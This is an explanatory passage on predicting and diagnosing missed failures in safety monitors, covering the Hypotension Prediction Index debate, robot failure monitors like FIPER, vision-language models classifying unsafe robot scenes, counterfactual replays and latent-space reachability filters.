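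When a predictor forecasts future images, small errors accumulate until the images look unlike any that the evaluator has trained on. The racing-car evaluator missed 0.4% of unsafe cases in real images, but 53% in a set of badly distorted forecast images that people had labelled by hand.

Mao and colleagues reduced that figure to 7% without any new labels. Their program makes several altered copies of each image, for example by rotating it or changing its colours, and adjusts the evaluator so that its verdicts on the copies become more confident and consistent. The gain was much smaller for the cart and pole, where misses on distorted images fell from 22% to 17%. An evaluator that makes the same mistake on every copy would keep making it, because its verdicts are already consistent.

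### Why calibration doesn't recover the misses

In the same study, calibration reduced the average gap between predicted and observed safety rates from 14 percentage points to about one for the direct image network at 180 steps.

The best calibration method for the racing car was isotonic regression. It replaces each raw score with the rate observed among cases with similar scores, and it never reverses the order of two cases. Suppose a network gives 100 windows a risk of 2%, and ten of them end in failure. Calibration corrects the risk to 10%. With an alarm threshold of 5%, the program then raises an alarm for all 100 windows, catching the ten failures and adding 90 false alarms. Calibration has not separated the failures from the safe windows, and an engineer could have got the same alarms by lowering the threshold on the raw scores.

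Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. In an earlier version of the work, Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2024), in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, balanced the test data as well as the training data, so half of the test cases were unsafe. A predictor calibrated on data like that would greatly overstate the risk on a track where one case in a hundred is unsafe. (Another form of calibration sets the alarm threshold to limit the miss rate, at a cost in false alarms.)

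### A blood-pressure index trained without the doubtful cases

The Hypotension Prediction Index is the best-documented case of a predictor whose developers left out the ambiguous cases between clearly safe and clearly failing. This commercial software from Edwards Lifesciences is used mainly during surgery. It analyses the arterial pressure wave and scores the risk of hypotension from 0 to 100, with hypotension defined as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least one minute. The developers' original validation, published in 2018, reported an AUROC of 0.95 for predicting hypotension five minutes ahead.

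In *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022) argue that the way the developers chose their cases probably contributed to such a high figure. For the unsafe cases, the developers took readings 5, 10 or 15 minutes before hypotension, whatever the pressure was at the time. For the safe cases, they took readings at the midpoint of a 30-minute stretch in which the pressure stayed above 75 mmHg.

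As a result, hypotension followed every reading below 75 mmHg in the data, which included no patients whose pressure dipped to 70 and then recovered. In the validation, a program could have raised an alarm at every pressure below 75 with no false alarms. The published curve does show a threshold with a specificity of about 100% and a sensitivity above 60%, which Enevoldsen and Vistisen consider highly improbable for real patients.

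The same selection may also have made the index itself worse. If low pressure always means hypotension in the training data, the other features of the pressure wave can only make predictions worse in that range. Enevoldsen and Vistisen suspect that the index therefore learned to predict almost entirely from the current pressure. It would then be least useful in the safe-looking state where a prediction would help most, when a patient's pressure is still normal but the wave already shows signs of trouble.

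The developers replied with a much larger test. In *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*, Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024), several of whom work for Edwards, analysed about 4.2 million readings from 2,022 patients. They scored the index once on cases selected in the original way and once on nearly every reading outside a hypotensive episode. The table gives the results for predictions made five minutes ahead.

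| Predictor and test | AUROC | Missed episodes | False alarms among safe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index, selected cases | 0.957 | 14% | 5% |
| Index, nearly all readings | 0.923 | 13% | 16% |
| Current pressure alone, nearly all readings | 0.932 | 14% | 14% |

The original selection left out doubtful cases, which mostly hid false alarms. The false alarms roughly tripled when those cases were included. The miss rate hardly changed, but only because the alarm threshold could be reset for each test. An anaesthetist who wanted to keep false alarms at 5% would need a higher threshold and would miss more episodes than expected from the original figures.

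The last row is a bigger problem for the index, because the pressure already on the monitor predicted hypotension just as well. Davies and colleagues correctly object that this is partly a statistical artefact, since pressure has to pass through 70 on its way to 65. But staff can already see the pressure, so the index is useful only if it adds information.

Davies and colleagues also deny that the index merely copies mean pressure. It is not one of the index's direct inputs, and at 75 mmHg the index can take any value from 7 to 98. In their data, pressure accounted for 77% of the variation in the index, which leaves some room for other information. In one of their comparisons, based on how many cases each method classified correctly, the index did 7.6% better with equal weights and better still when safe cases counted ten times as much.

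They defend leaving out the middle range by arguing that illness rarely has a sharp boundary. This is a reasonable way to form two clear groups for research, but a monitor in an operating theatre also has to score the patients in between.

Their most practical argument concerns overtreatment. Only 18% of readings of 72 mmHg led to hypotension within 15 minutes, so treating every patient at that pressure would usually be unnecessary. But this only counts in favour of the index if its own alarms are right more often. Mulder and colleagues (2024), in *The hypotension prediction index is equally effective*, compared the two in 100 surgical patients. About 32% of the index's alarms were correct, against 33% for an alarm at a threshold of 72 mmHg. (The second figure is higher than 18% probably because the alarm also covers pressures closer to 65.)

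Results from intensive care are even less favourable. In patients on blood-filtering machines for kidney failure, *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy* (2026) found that pressure during correct alarms averaged 63.4 mmHg, already below the limit. Only about 2% of those readings were above 70 mmHg. Alarms came an average of 103 seconds before the episode, although the developers designed the index to give 5 to 15 minutes' warning. In these patients, the index worked more like a detector of low pressure than a predictor, though results in operating theatres may differ.

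Three of the four randomised trials that Enevoldsen and Vistisen reviewed found less hypotension when staff used the index, but the largest found no difference. Staff who receive more alarms may watch the pressure more closely, so the positive trials don't show that the index predicts better than a pressure alarm. *Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index* (2026) describes a planned randomised trial that will test more directly whether a plain pressure alarm prevents hypotension as well as the index does.

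Nobody yet knows how many of the missed episodes were avoidable. Enevoldsen and Vistisen recommend choosing safe and unsafe outcomes first, then looking back the same number of minutes from each, without restricting the earlier pressure. One small study of 77 episodes did this and found an AUROC of 0.77 for the existing index. A new index trained on the full range of patients might detect early signs in the pressure wave, or it might show that there are few to detect. *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension* (Vistisen and Enevoldsen, 2024) calls for the developers to revalidate or rebuild the index.

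### Monitors that look for unusual inputs

Because failures are scarce, some roboticists train monitors on successful runs alone and treat unusual behaviour as a warning. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes one such monitor, FIPER, for robots that learn tasks by imitating people. It raises an alarm only when two signals, each summed over a short period, are high at the same time.

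One of FIPER's two signals measures how unfamiliar the robot's observations are. FIPER has a network with fixed random weights and a second network trained to reproduce the first one's outputs on observations from successful runs. The second network wasn't trained on unfamiliar observations, so the two outputs differ more on those. The other signal measures how scattered the possible movements are when the robot's software generates many from the same observations. The signal stays low if the movements fall into a few tight groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

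Both signals can stay low before a failure that starts from a safe-looking state. Two cars driving 30 metres apart are a familiar sight. A robot trained to pour from opaque bottles may receive ordinary images and plan one consistent movement whether the bottle is full of rice or empty.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks, three in simulation and two with real robots, including stacking blocks and folding a rope. The table shows how FIPER's errors depend on the alarm rule and the method for setting thresholds.

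| Alarm when | Threshold | Failed runs missed | Successful runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals are high | Separate limit for each time step | 8% | 35% |
| Both signals are high | Band around the average successful run | 28% | 16% |
| Both signals are high | Same limit throughout | 41% | 13% |
| Either signal is high | Same limit throughout | 7% | 57% |

The main result, in the first row, is a balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 69% for the best of four earlier methods. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of failed and successful runs classified correctly. Correct alarms came on average 30% of the way through the maximum run length, which is early enough to be useful in many tasks.

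FIPER's mathematical guarantee limits only false alarms in successful runs under familiar conditions. A similar guarantee for the miss rate would require examples of failures, which FIPER is designed to work without. The existing guarantee also doesn't cover the separate thresholds for each time step that produced the 8% miss rate.

That miss rate partly reflects how the test failures were produced. Römer and colleagues made the robots fail by changing things such as the size of the blocks or the starting position of the rope. Many failures therefore began in unfamiliar scenes, which are the easiest for FIPER to recognise. Some runs also failed without any such change, and on average both signals were higher in those runs than in successful runs with changed conditions. FIPER can therefore probably catch some failures that begin in familiar scenes, likely because the robot drifts into an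 unusual position before it fails. If a scene looks ordinary until the last moment, FIPER has no warning sign to detect.

### When a better controller makes a monitor miss more

A monitor's miss rate also depends on the machine it monitors. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, showed this with a simulated car. A neural network drove the car, while a separate safety monitor looked for obstacles with a laser scanner and braked if a collision seemed imminent. The monitor followed the same fixed rules throughout the study.

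The team saved the driving network at five stages of training and tested each version on 2,400 trips through a simulated town. They let the car drive without the monitor until it crashed or arrived, then replayed each crash with the monitor able to brake in the last two seconds. The table compares the second and fifth versions.

| | Second version, normal traffic | Fifth version, normal traffic | Second version, twice as many vehicles | Fifth version, twice as many vehicles |
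|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of those crashes not prevented by the monitor | 24% | 43% | 25% | 40% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 | 0.173 | 0.204 |

The fifth version of the network clearly drove better than the second. But with twice as many vehicles on the road, the car crashed 18% more often with the fifth version and the monitor than with the second version and the same monitor. Terrosi and colleagues explain that the network had learned to handle many of the situations in which the monitor used to help. A larger share of the remaining crashes were of a kind the monitor couldn't prevent.

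The same thing could happen to a trained predictor. If the failures in its training data come from an old controller, they may include few of the kind that a new controller still causes. Retraining the predictor on the new controller's failures would help, but a better controller fails less often, so collecting them takes longer.

Averaged over all traffic levels, an engineer who assumed that the monitor worked as well with the fifth version of the controller as with the second would have expected 0.107 crashes per kilometre, but the simulated car had 0.174. It was still much safer than with the first version. The simulation was crude, all five versions came from the same course of training, and even the best one crashed about once every three and a half kilometres without the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues therefore offer the result as proof that the effect can occur, without claiming that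 it is common in real cars. They recommend testing the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller.

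## How to find out why a failure was missed

A recording of a missed failure usually doesn't show whether the cause was a late input, a hidden condition, an action before the window or poor training. The cause matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A new sensor, for example, is probably a waste of money if the failures come from sudden braking. Six tests, done in order, can distinguish most of these causes.

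1. **Group the failures by the state in which they started** and compare the miss rates. A group with an unusually high rate is the place to look first.
2. **Lengthen the window backwards.** If a predictor with more history catches failures that the original missed, earlier actions or events probably mattered.
3. **Move the prediction time forward**, closer to the failure. A sudden jump in accuracy dates the late input.
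4. **Give a test model the actions that really followed the window.** The gain measures what late inputs cost.
5. **Add a sensor, or the true state if the system runs in a simulator.** The gain measures what hidden conditions cost.
6. **Replay the run with only the suspected action changed.** If the failure disappears, it depended on that action.

If none of these helps, the likely explanations are poor training and chance.

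A deployed predictor won't have the future actions used in step 4, so that model is useful only for diagnosis. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting people's decisions from their past behaviour, similarly gave models unusually informative inputs to see whether their predictions improved. A large improvement suggests that the normal input presented the evidence badly. If predictions improve little, the decision may depend on something that nobody recorded, or the labels may be ambiguous.

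### One hundred invented misses

In an invented example, warehouse robots carry stacks of crates. A predictor reads the last five seconds of camera images, speed commands and steering commands. It must raise an alarm at least three seconds before a robot drops its load, because the robot needs that long to slow down gently. The predictor runs for a year without anyone acting on its alarms, so the engineers see every outcome. The robots drop 400 loads, and the predictor misses 100 of the drops.

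The engineers train a separate test model for each change to the input. They set every alarm threshold to give false alarms on 5% of safe trips, as the original does, because a model could otherwise catch more drops just by raising more alarms. As a control, they retrain the original predictor with the same data and inputs. The retrained copy catches three of the 100 drops that the original missed but misses three that the original caught, so retraining alone could explain a difference of two or three drops.

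| Invented results | Clear aisle | Turning | On a ramp | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped loads | 80 | 200 | 120 | 400 |
| Misses | 60 | 15 | 25 | 100 |
| Misses that a 60-second window catches | 3 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| Misses that an estimate one second before the drop catches | 45 | 8 | 10 | 63 |
| Misses that a model with the true future actions catches | 41 | 3 | 3 | 47 |
| Misses that a model with a load sensor catches | 9 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
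| Misses that a model with the longer window, future actions and load sensor catches | 50 | 10 | 16 | 76 |
| Drops that disappear in a replay without the suspected action | 37 | 2 | 1 | 40 |

### Where the misses start

The predictor misses 75% of the drops that start in a clear aisle, compared with 21% on ramps and 7.5% in turns. The high rate is expected because a clear aisle looks safe, but engineers can use it to decide which recordings to examine first.

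Miss rates are unreliable for groups with few failures. If only five drops had started at the loading dock and the predictor had missed three, the measured miss rate would be 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. For the clear aisle, where the predictor missed 60 of 80 drops, the range is 64% to 84%. Engineers should also choose the groups before they look at the misses, because dividing the data in enough ways will produce a group that looks bad by chance.

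A simulator avoids the shortage of cases. Phan and colleagues used one to check, region by region, small networks that predicted failures from a simulated system's complete state. They divided the possible states of the pendulum and the spiking neuron into a grid of 20 by 20 cells and tested a network on 10,000 new cases in each cell. The network made no errors in most cells, and the errors it did make lay along the border between states that lead to failure and states that don't. For the neuron, misses made up 0.09% of all test cases, but the upper confidence limits for single cells reached 3.8%.

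The network missed those failures because it had learned the border slightly wrong. It received the whole state, so missing information can't have been the cause. On a real machine, sensor noise could produce the same pattern. Missed failures that start far from any known border, like most of those in the clear aisle, are more likely to involve something outside the window.

How often the machine enters each region also matters. In *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018) extended the method to six systems, including a car's powertrain. A network classified 96.7% of powertrain states correctly when the states were drawn evenly from the whole range. A network trained partly on states that the powertrain reaches in operation, and tested only on such states, classified all of them correctly. An engineer who looked only at the first figure might spend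 months on errors that rarely occur in use.

### Longer windows and later estimates

In the warehouse, the 60-second window catches 12 of the missed failures, seven of them on ramps. The extra data show that these seven robots had bumped over a door sill about 40 seconds earlier, which probably shifted the crates. But a gain from a longer window doesn't always mean that an earlier action caused the failure. A minute of data can also reveal a condition that was present the whole time, such as a top-heavy load, which sways a little in every turn.

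The engineers then move the estimate closer to the drop in half-second steps. Two seconds before the drop, the test model catches five of the 60 clear-aisle misses. At 1.5 seconds it catches 40, so the decisive input usually enters the data during that half second. A slow sensor would make the input seem to occur later than it did. If accuracy had risen gradually, the engineers would suspect a danger that builds up, such as crates sliding a little at a time.

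A longer window that brings no gain is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to use the extra data. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues ran into this problem in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (November 2026). They used three vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, to classify scenes from moving robots as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The models were Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, and none had been trained on the recordings used in the test. The data were 34,912 frames from 25 recordings made in offices, other indoor spaces and outdoor crowds. Each model received between 2 and 32 recent frames, ending with the current one, either alone or with data on the robot's motion and its distance from obstacles.

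The effect of adding earlier frames differed by model. With motion and distance data, Qwen's accuracy rose from 68.6% with 2 frames to 72.8% with 32. From images alone, InternVL's accuracy fell from 66.1% to 54.2%, while LLaVA's rose from 61.1% to 66.9%, with most of the gain reached by 4 frames. If the models had mainly lacked information about earlier events, more frames should have helped all three, provided they could use them, which InternVL evidently couldn't.

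None of the 96 combinations of model, input and history length recognised more than 15 of the 1,419 unsafe frames (1.06%). This is hard to see from overall accuracy, which was as high as 73.4%, because a program that always answered "safe" would have scored 71.6%.

The models were judging the current frame, when the danger was already present, so late inputs can't explain such a low figure. Farooq and colleagues suggest that blur or blocked views at the moment of near-contact may have made the images hard to read, but that can't be the whole explanation, because adding the distance data didn't help either. The instructions may have contributed, since they described an unsafe state as contact, "extreme proximity" or an unavoidable collision, while the labels used fixed distances, such as less than 0.6 metres from a pedestrian in one set of recordings. The team deliberately left those distances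 out of the instructions to avoid giving away the labelling rule, so a model could reasonably classify a person half a metre away as only potentially unsafe.

The models did better at giving some warning. Farooq and colleagues treated "potentially unsafe" as a warning and checked its timing for 86 unsafe events. They counted a warning as useful if it left the robot enough time to react and brake but came no more than five seconds earlier than necessary.

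| Model and input | Useful | Too early | Too late | No warning before the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 frames | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, 6 frames | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen, 6 frames with motion and distance data | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |
| Qwen, 32 frames with motion and distance data | 14 | 42 | 10 | 20 |

InternVL with six frames gave some warning before 84 of the 86 events, but it also often warned when nothing was wrong. Its overall accuracy of 54.3% implies that it gave at least 24% of the safe frames one of the two labels that suggest danger. For Qwen, an engineer who chose the window length by accuracy alone would have picked the longest history, which left 20 events without a warning, compared with eight for six frames.

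All three models are small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and are well behind the best current ones. The unsafe frames come from a few recordings, and neighbouring frames look much alike, so the 1,419 frames provide far less evidence than the same number of independent frames would.

### Future actions and hidden conditions

In the warehouse, the model given the true future actions receives the commands from the two seconds after the window closes. It catches 47 previously missed failures, 41 of them in the clear aisle. In most of these cases, the traffic software had suddenly ordered the robot to give way, and the robot had braked hard.

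The two seconds end one second before the drop. A longer stretch could reveal the outcome, because a robot stops once its crates are on the floor. Even two seconds may be too long, since a robot may brake *because* its load has begun to slide. The gain can then overstate what the actions caused. The gain can also be too small if the decisive input was an outside event that never appears in the robot's commands, such as a person bumping into the crates.

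The load sensor measures how high the weight sits, and the model that has it catches 20 misses. The model with future actions catches 47, including nine of the same ones. In those nine cases, the load was top-heavy and fell under hard braking, and either fact alone raised the estimated risk enough for an alarm. The separate gains therefore can't be added up, as with the two causes in the two-car example. The three models with one addition each catch 70 different misses between them, and a model with all three additions catches 76.

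With a simulator, the engineers could skip the sensor and give the test model the true position and weight of every crate. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021), in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, built on Phan's work with predictors that receive only partial and noisy observations. Training one predictor on such observations and another on the simulator's full state would show how much the real sensors leave out. (The mutual information score described earlier is a quicker first check, but it can miss a sensor's value for forecasting.)

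### Signals that may only recognise a changed scene

An added signal can improve a test score without carrying any information about the coming failure. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) looked for warning signs inside OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They recorded the activity of one internal layer at every step of five simulated tasks. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle in some runs cut the success rate from 57% to 17%. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the recorded activity to recognise the last steps before a failure.

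Mahato and Ren compared early and late steps within failed runs, all of which had the rectangle, so the probe could not score well just by detecting the rectangle. It could have done so if they had compared failed runs with the rectangle to successful runs without it. The probe's AUROC was 0.972. A simpler signal, how much the robot's chosen action varied when they shifted the image slightly, scored 0.496, no better than guessing.

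They also applied the probe, without retraining, to runs in which the camera image jittered. The AUROC fell to 0.689. That is still above chance, so the probe had learned about more than black rectangles, but it worked much less well on jittered images. A planned third check, with changed colours, produced no failures in 100 runs and so couldn't test the probe. That result is odd, since 43 of the 100 runs with normal images failed.

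The probe may have relied on other shortcuts. The steps before a failure come late in a run, so the probe could score well just by detecting how far the task had progressed. The training and test runs used the same tasks and starting positions, so the probe may have learned those particular scenes. Mahato and Ren acknowledge both problems and describe their result as separating the steps after the fact, not as prediction on new runs. They recommend testing on new starting positions and comparing the probe with a predictor that uses only the images.

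The failure times are another reason for doubt. One rule recorded a failure when the robot had made almost no progress for 25 steps, and the probe had to recognise the 15 steps before that moment. The robot was already stuck during all 15, so in these cases the probe was detecting failures that had already begun. Nobody had checked the recorded times by hand.

The probe raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per normal run. Some may have been justified, since many normal runs fail. Some were also guaranteed, because the threshold flagged the top 5% of scores from those same runs. But an operator would soon tire of three warnings per task.

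Later papers address parts of this problem. *ActProbe* (2026) reports that internal signals transfer poorly to new tasks because they mix the appearance of the scene with the robot's behaviour. Its predictor therefore uses only the robot's actions. *VLA-Scope* (2026) gives the predictor the type of scene change as a separate input. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses the time of failure in both training and testing, and also predicts the type of failure.

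### Replaying the run

A replay tests the cause more directly than any change to the predictor. The warehouse engineers load each of the 47 runs into a simulator, restore the state just before the hard braking, substitute gentle braking and let the run continue. The load stays on in 40 runs but still falls in the other seven, so the braking in those seven was probably a response to crates that were already sliding.

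Reading the recording can't replace this test. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), which is about software agents, argues that a label assigned from a finished record can't separate a cause from something that happened alongside it. Actual replays are rare in that field. Two coders went through 41 papers on failure analysis, looking for any that restored a usable intermediate state and continued the same agent from there. One coder found one such paper, and the other found three.

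One replay is rarely enough, because the rest of the run may go differently each time. *ReplayRCA* (2026) resets a software agent's environment to just before the suspected step, replaces one action and lets the agent continue. It repeats this several times and counts how often the agent completes the task. The engineer also needs to replay the run with the original action, because a failure that was partly bad luck may disappear without any change. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the same agent generate one step again several times and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. It also includes a rule to account for the fact that changing an early step reruns everything after it.

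If nobody knows which action to suspect, a program can search for it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses a third of a fixed number of simulation runs to find which elements of the situation were necessary for the failure. It then changes only those elements and looks for the run most similar to the failed one that avoids the failure.

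*WhatIf* (2026), a method for robot arms, calculates how much better the best alternative action would have done than the one taken, averaged over the physical conditions that fit the recording. If the difference is zero, the robot was already in the unavoidable set, where no action could have prevented the failure, and only an earlier alarm could have helped.

The results of a replay depend on how accurate the simulator is. If it models friction between crates badly, gentle braking may look safer than it is. Learned simulators can also be too optimistic about bad actions. In one experiment in *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), a robot world model trained with 140 of the robot's ordinary failures gave successful and failed actions almost the same value, with a gap of 0.014. A second model, trained with 140 failures made by changing an action partway through a run, had a gap of 0.124.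 The test cases were also made by altering actions, which probably favoured the second model. Before relying on a replay, engineers should check that the simulator reproduces the original failure when they change nothing.

### Retraining on the misses

In the warehouse, the model with all three additions still misses 24 failures. Nine of them began on ramps, which were rare in the training data. The engineers retrain the original predictor with five times as many ramp trips, keeping its inputs and false-alarm rate the same, and it catches seven of the nine. Poor training probably caused those seven misses. The other 17 may be due to chance or to a cause that nobody tested, such as a wet floor.

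A more direct approach is to retrain the predictor on the cases it missed. Phan and colleagues did this for the spiking neuron, using 31 missed cases found over nine rounds of testing. On 10,000 new cases, misses fell from 13 to zero, while false alarms rose from 9 to 71. The network had learned to treat a wider strip along the border between safe and unsafe states as unsafe.

In the 2018 study, Phan and colleagues searched for misses with a program that looks for states where the network's answer differs most from the true one. For the neuron, a quadcopter and a helicopter, the search stopped finding misses after five to ten rounds of retraining, and false alarms rose only slightly. For the powertrain, it kept finding about 70 per round. After 150 rounds, misses had fallen from 0.33% to 0.15% of cases, but false alarms had risen from 0.48% to 2.89%, or about 13 extra false alarms for every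 miss removed. Lowering the alarm threshold reduced misses to 0.21% and added only about two false alarms for every miss removed, so retraining was an inefficient way to make the powertrain network more cautious.

Adding more data of every kind worked better. When the team increased the powertrain's training set from 20,000 cases to a million, misses fell from 1.28% to 0.33% and false alarms from about 2.0% to 0.4%. A fall in both kinds of error is good evidence that the model had been poorly trained. If misses fall but false alarms rise, the model may only be predicting failure more often, which is all that retraining could achieve in the two-car example.

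### When field records are too thin

Outside a simulator, recordings often contain too little information to show why a failure was missed. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, recommends tracing each failure back to the first thing that went wrong. In the survey's example, a robot approaches an obstacle hidden from view. Its internal state no longer includes the obstacle, its world model predicts a clear path, its planner chooses that path, and a delay in carrying out commands leaves too little time to stop. A video of the collision would be consistent with an error at any of these steps.

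Wang and colleagues suggest changing one part at a time and checking whether the robot's decision changes. An engineer can remove an object from the internal state, shorten the forecast, or check whether the planner tends to pick actions the model is uncertain about. This requires a record of what the robot's software held at each moment. The survey found that few studies show the whole chain from prediction to consequence.

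Operators can make later investigations easier by storing the predictor's exact input and score, the commands and their times, and the software version for every run, including safe runs to compare the misses with. Even with these records, a fleet that has only three similar failures a year has too few for most of the six tests. Investigators can still replay a single failure if the record is complete enough to restore the system's state just before it.

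## Telling the predictor which actions are planned or possible

A predictor in real use can't receive the true future commands, as the warehouse test model did, but a robot's software has often already planned its next action. Engineers can give a predictor that planned action, a forecast of what other people or machines will probably do, or a limit on what they could do.

### Predicting the result of a planned action

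An ordinary predictor averages the risk over everything the machine might do next, whereas an action-conditioned predictor estimates the risk if the machine takes one specified action.

Suppose that 2% of the windows recorded in clear aisles come just before an order to brake hard, and that hard braking drops the load in 30% of cases. Without hard braking, the risk is 0.1%. The average risk is then 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.7%, so a predictor with a 5% threshold raises no alarm. The traffic software could send each order to the predictor before the motors receive it, without any new sensor on the robot. An order to brake hard would then raise the estimate to 30% and trigger the alarm before the braking starts.

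A program that checks planned actions usually works like this:

1. The controller proposes one or more actions.
2. A world model predicts what each would lead to.
3. An evaluator scores the predicted situations.
4. The program carries out an acceptable action, or the best of those proposed.

Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, tried this with a robot arm that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The controller proposed eight sequences of 16 movements, each lasting about a second, and the program carried out the sequence with the best predicted result. With ordinary predictions, this worked no better than running the controller without a check. How the egg slides depends partly on friction, which the cameras don't show, and the world model overestimated how well risky movements would turn out. With deliberately pessimistic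 predictions, explained below, the success rate rose from 35% to 70%, though in only 20 trials per method.

An action-conditioned prediction applies only to the action it was made for. If the program checks a gentle turn and a person then steps in front of the robot, the result for the turn doesn't show what hard braking would do. The program can check the new command before carrying it out, but it can't give a warning before the plan changes. A check at that point may be early enough for a safety filter that can replace the command, but not for a person who needs several seconds to respond. At Munich there was no planned push to give the predictor, because the first record of the push was the stick movement itself.

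A model trained on ordinary records can also learn the reason for an action as if it were the action's effect. This is how the glucose network learned that insulin raises glucose. Nakamura and colleagues and Mootz and colleagues largely avoided this problem by training on machines that moved at random, so the actions had no hidden reasons. Random actions are easy to use in a simulator but would be unsafe with patients or airliners.

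### Weighing what others will probably do

Most drivers don't share their plans, so a program has to forecast them. It lists the likely actions, gives each a probability, predicts the result of each, and averages the risks, weighted by those probabilities.

In the two-car example, this still gives 1%, unless the program has evidence that changes the probabilities, such as brake lights further up the road.

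Even without such evidence, the forecast lets the rear car compare its options. The crash risk is 1% if it stays 30 metres behind and zero if it drops back to 38.3 metres before any braking starts. Easing off the accelerator has very little downside, so it may be worthwhile even when the risk is far too low to justify an alarm.

Many programs draw a random sample of futures instead of listing them all. With ten samples, there is less than a 10% chance that any of them includes an event as rare as this braking. A program would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of including it.

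Shetty, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity*, work through a harder case. A self-driving car wants to turn left across oncoming traffic, but a queue of vehicles blocks its view. An oncoming driver first sees the turning car from 12 metres away, takes at least 0.7 seconds to react and then brakes at 4 m/s². The driver is sure to stop in time only at 17 mph (27 km/h) or less.

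At 25 mph (40 km/h), the oncoming car needs about 23 metres to stop, so the turn is dangerous if a hidden car would arrive during an interval of about one second. If one car passes every ten seconds on average, the chance of such a conflict is about 10%. Drivers usually manage to avoid a collision, and Shetty and colleagues use an estimate of 1,490 conflicts for every collision. The collision risk would then be about one in 15,000 turns.

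Strictly speaking, the oncoming car is a hidden condition, since it is already on the road, but here too the program can't tell which turn is dangerous. Shetty and colleagues recommend connecting vehicles to each other and to roadside sensors. Messages could reveal the hidden car, or whether the driver behind a merging car will make room. This would turn the other driver's late input into a planned action, as long as the driver keeps to the plan. The connections require equipment on vehicles and roads that the carmaker doesn't control, and they bring security risks.

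### Whether failure can happen and whether the machine can avoid it

Engineers can also leave out probabilities and check whether the machine can avoid failure *whatever* others do within stated limits. This test is more useful than two simpler alarms. At most moments in ordinary traffic, failure is possible but the machine can still avoid it, so an alarm wherever failure can happen (the possible set) would sound almost constantly. An alarm only where the machine can't avoid failure (the unavoidable set) would come too late.

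A safety value function gives the answer as a number for each state, namely the smallest safety margin that the machine can still guarantee from then on. The backward calculation described earlier finds this number. If inputs outside the machine's control also matter, the recursion takes the worst of them:

*V*(*s*) = min{ ℓ(*s*), max over *a* of [ min over *d* of *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*, *d*)) ] }

Here ℓ(*s*) is the margin in the current state *s*, and *a* is the machine's action. The disturbance *d* is any input the machine doesn't control, such as a gust or another driver's braking, and *f* gives the next state. The machine picks the action that gives the best result if the worst disturbance follows. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) defines a value for each combination of state, action and disturbance, so a filter can check a single proposed action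 against the worst disturbance.

In an invented example, a cleaning robot works on a landing at the top of some stairs. The floor is divided into numbered cells, and the robot falls if it enters cell 0. Each second it can stay still or move one cell in either direction, and then someone may push it towards the stairs. The table shows which cells the calculation flags when it covers the next three seconds.

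| Assumption | Flagged cells |
|---|---|
| The robot moves as well as it can and nobody pushes it | None |
| The robot moves as well as it can, with pushes of up to one cell | None |
| The robot moves as well as it can, with pushes of up to two cells | 1, 2 and 3 |
| The robot may move in any way and nobody pushes it | 1, 2 and 3 |

With pushes of two cells, the robot ends up at least one cell closer to the stairs each second, however well it moves. Looking ahead another second therefore flags another cell, and without a time limit the whole landing is unsafe. The last row has the same flagged cells only because the robot could drive itself down the stairs, which a filter that controls its movements can prevent.

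### Learning the value function from images

No program can list every possible camera image as if it were a cell on a landing. Nakamura and colleagues therefore calculate the value function in the latent state of a world model, a method called latent-space reachability. In their simplest test, a simulated car moved at a fixed speed, could go straight or turn left or right, and had to avoid a round obstacle. The method has four steps:

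1. They recorded 2,000 runs with random steering and trained a world model on the images, headings and actions.
2. They trained a classifier to give a positive margin to images of safe situations and a negative one to images of collisions.
3. A value network then trained inside the world model. Each practice run began from a recorded image and continued for up to 25 imagined steps, while training adjusted the network to fit the recursion.
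4. In use, the program predicts one step ahead with the proposed action. If the value of the predicted state is too low, the program substitutes the action with the highest value.

This version has no separate disturbance. If the world model predicts several possible next states, the recursion uses their average value.

The test was simple enough for the team to calculate the right answers exactly. From 250 starting states where the car could avoid the obstacle, the version that used images avoided it in 240, and a version given the car's true position avoided it in 246. The image version missed about 1.4% of the states where a collision was unavoidable and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the others, while the true-position version missed 5% and wrongly flagged 1%. Using images reduced performance only slightly here, and the filter erred slightly more on the side of caution.

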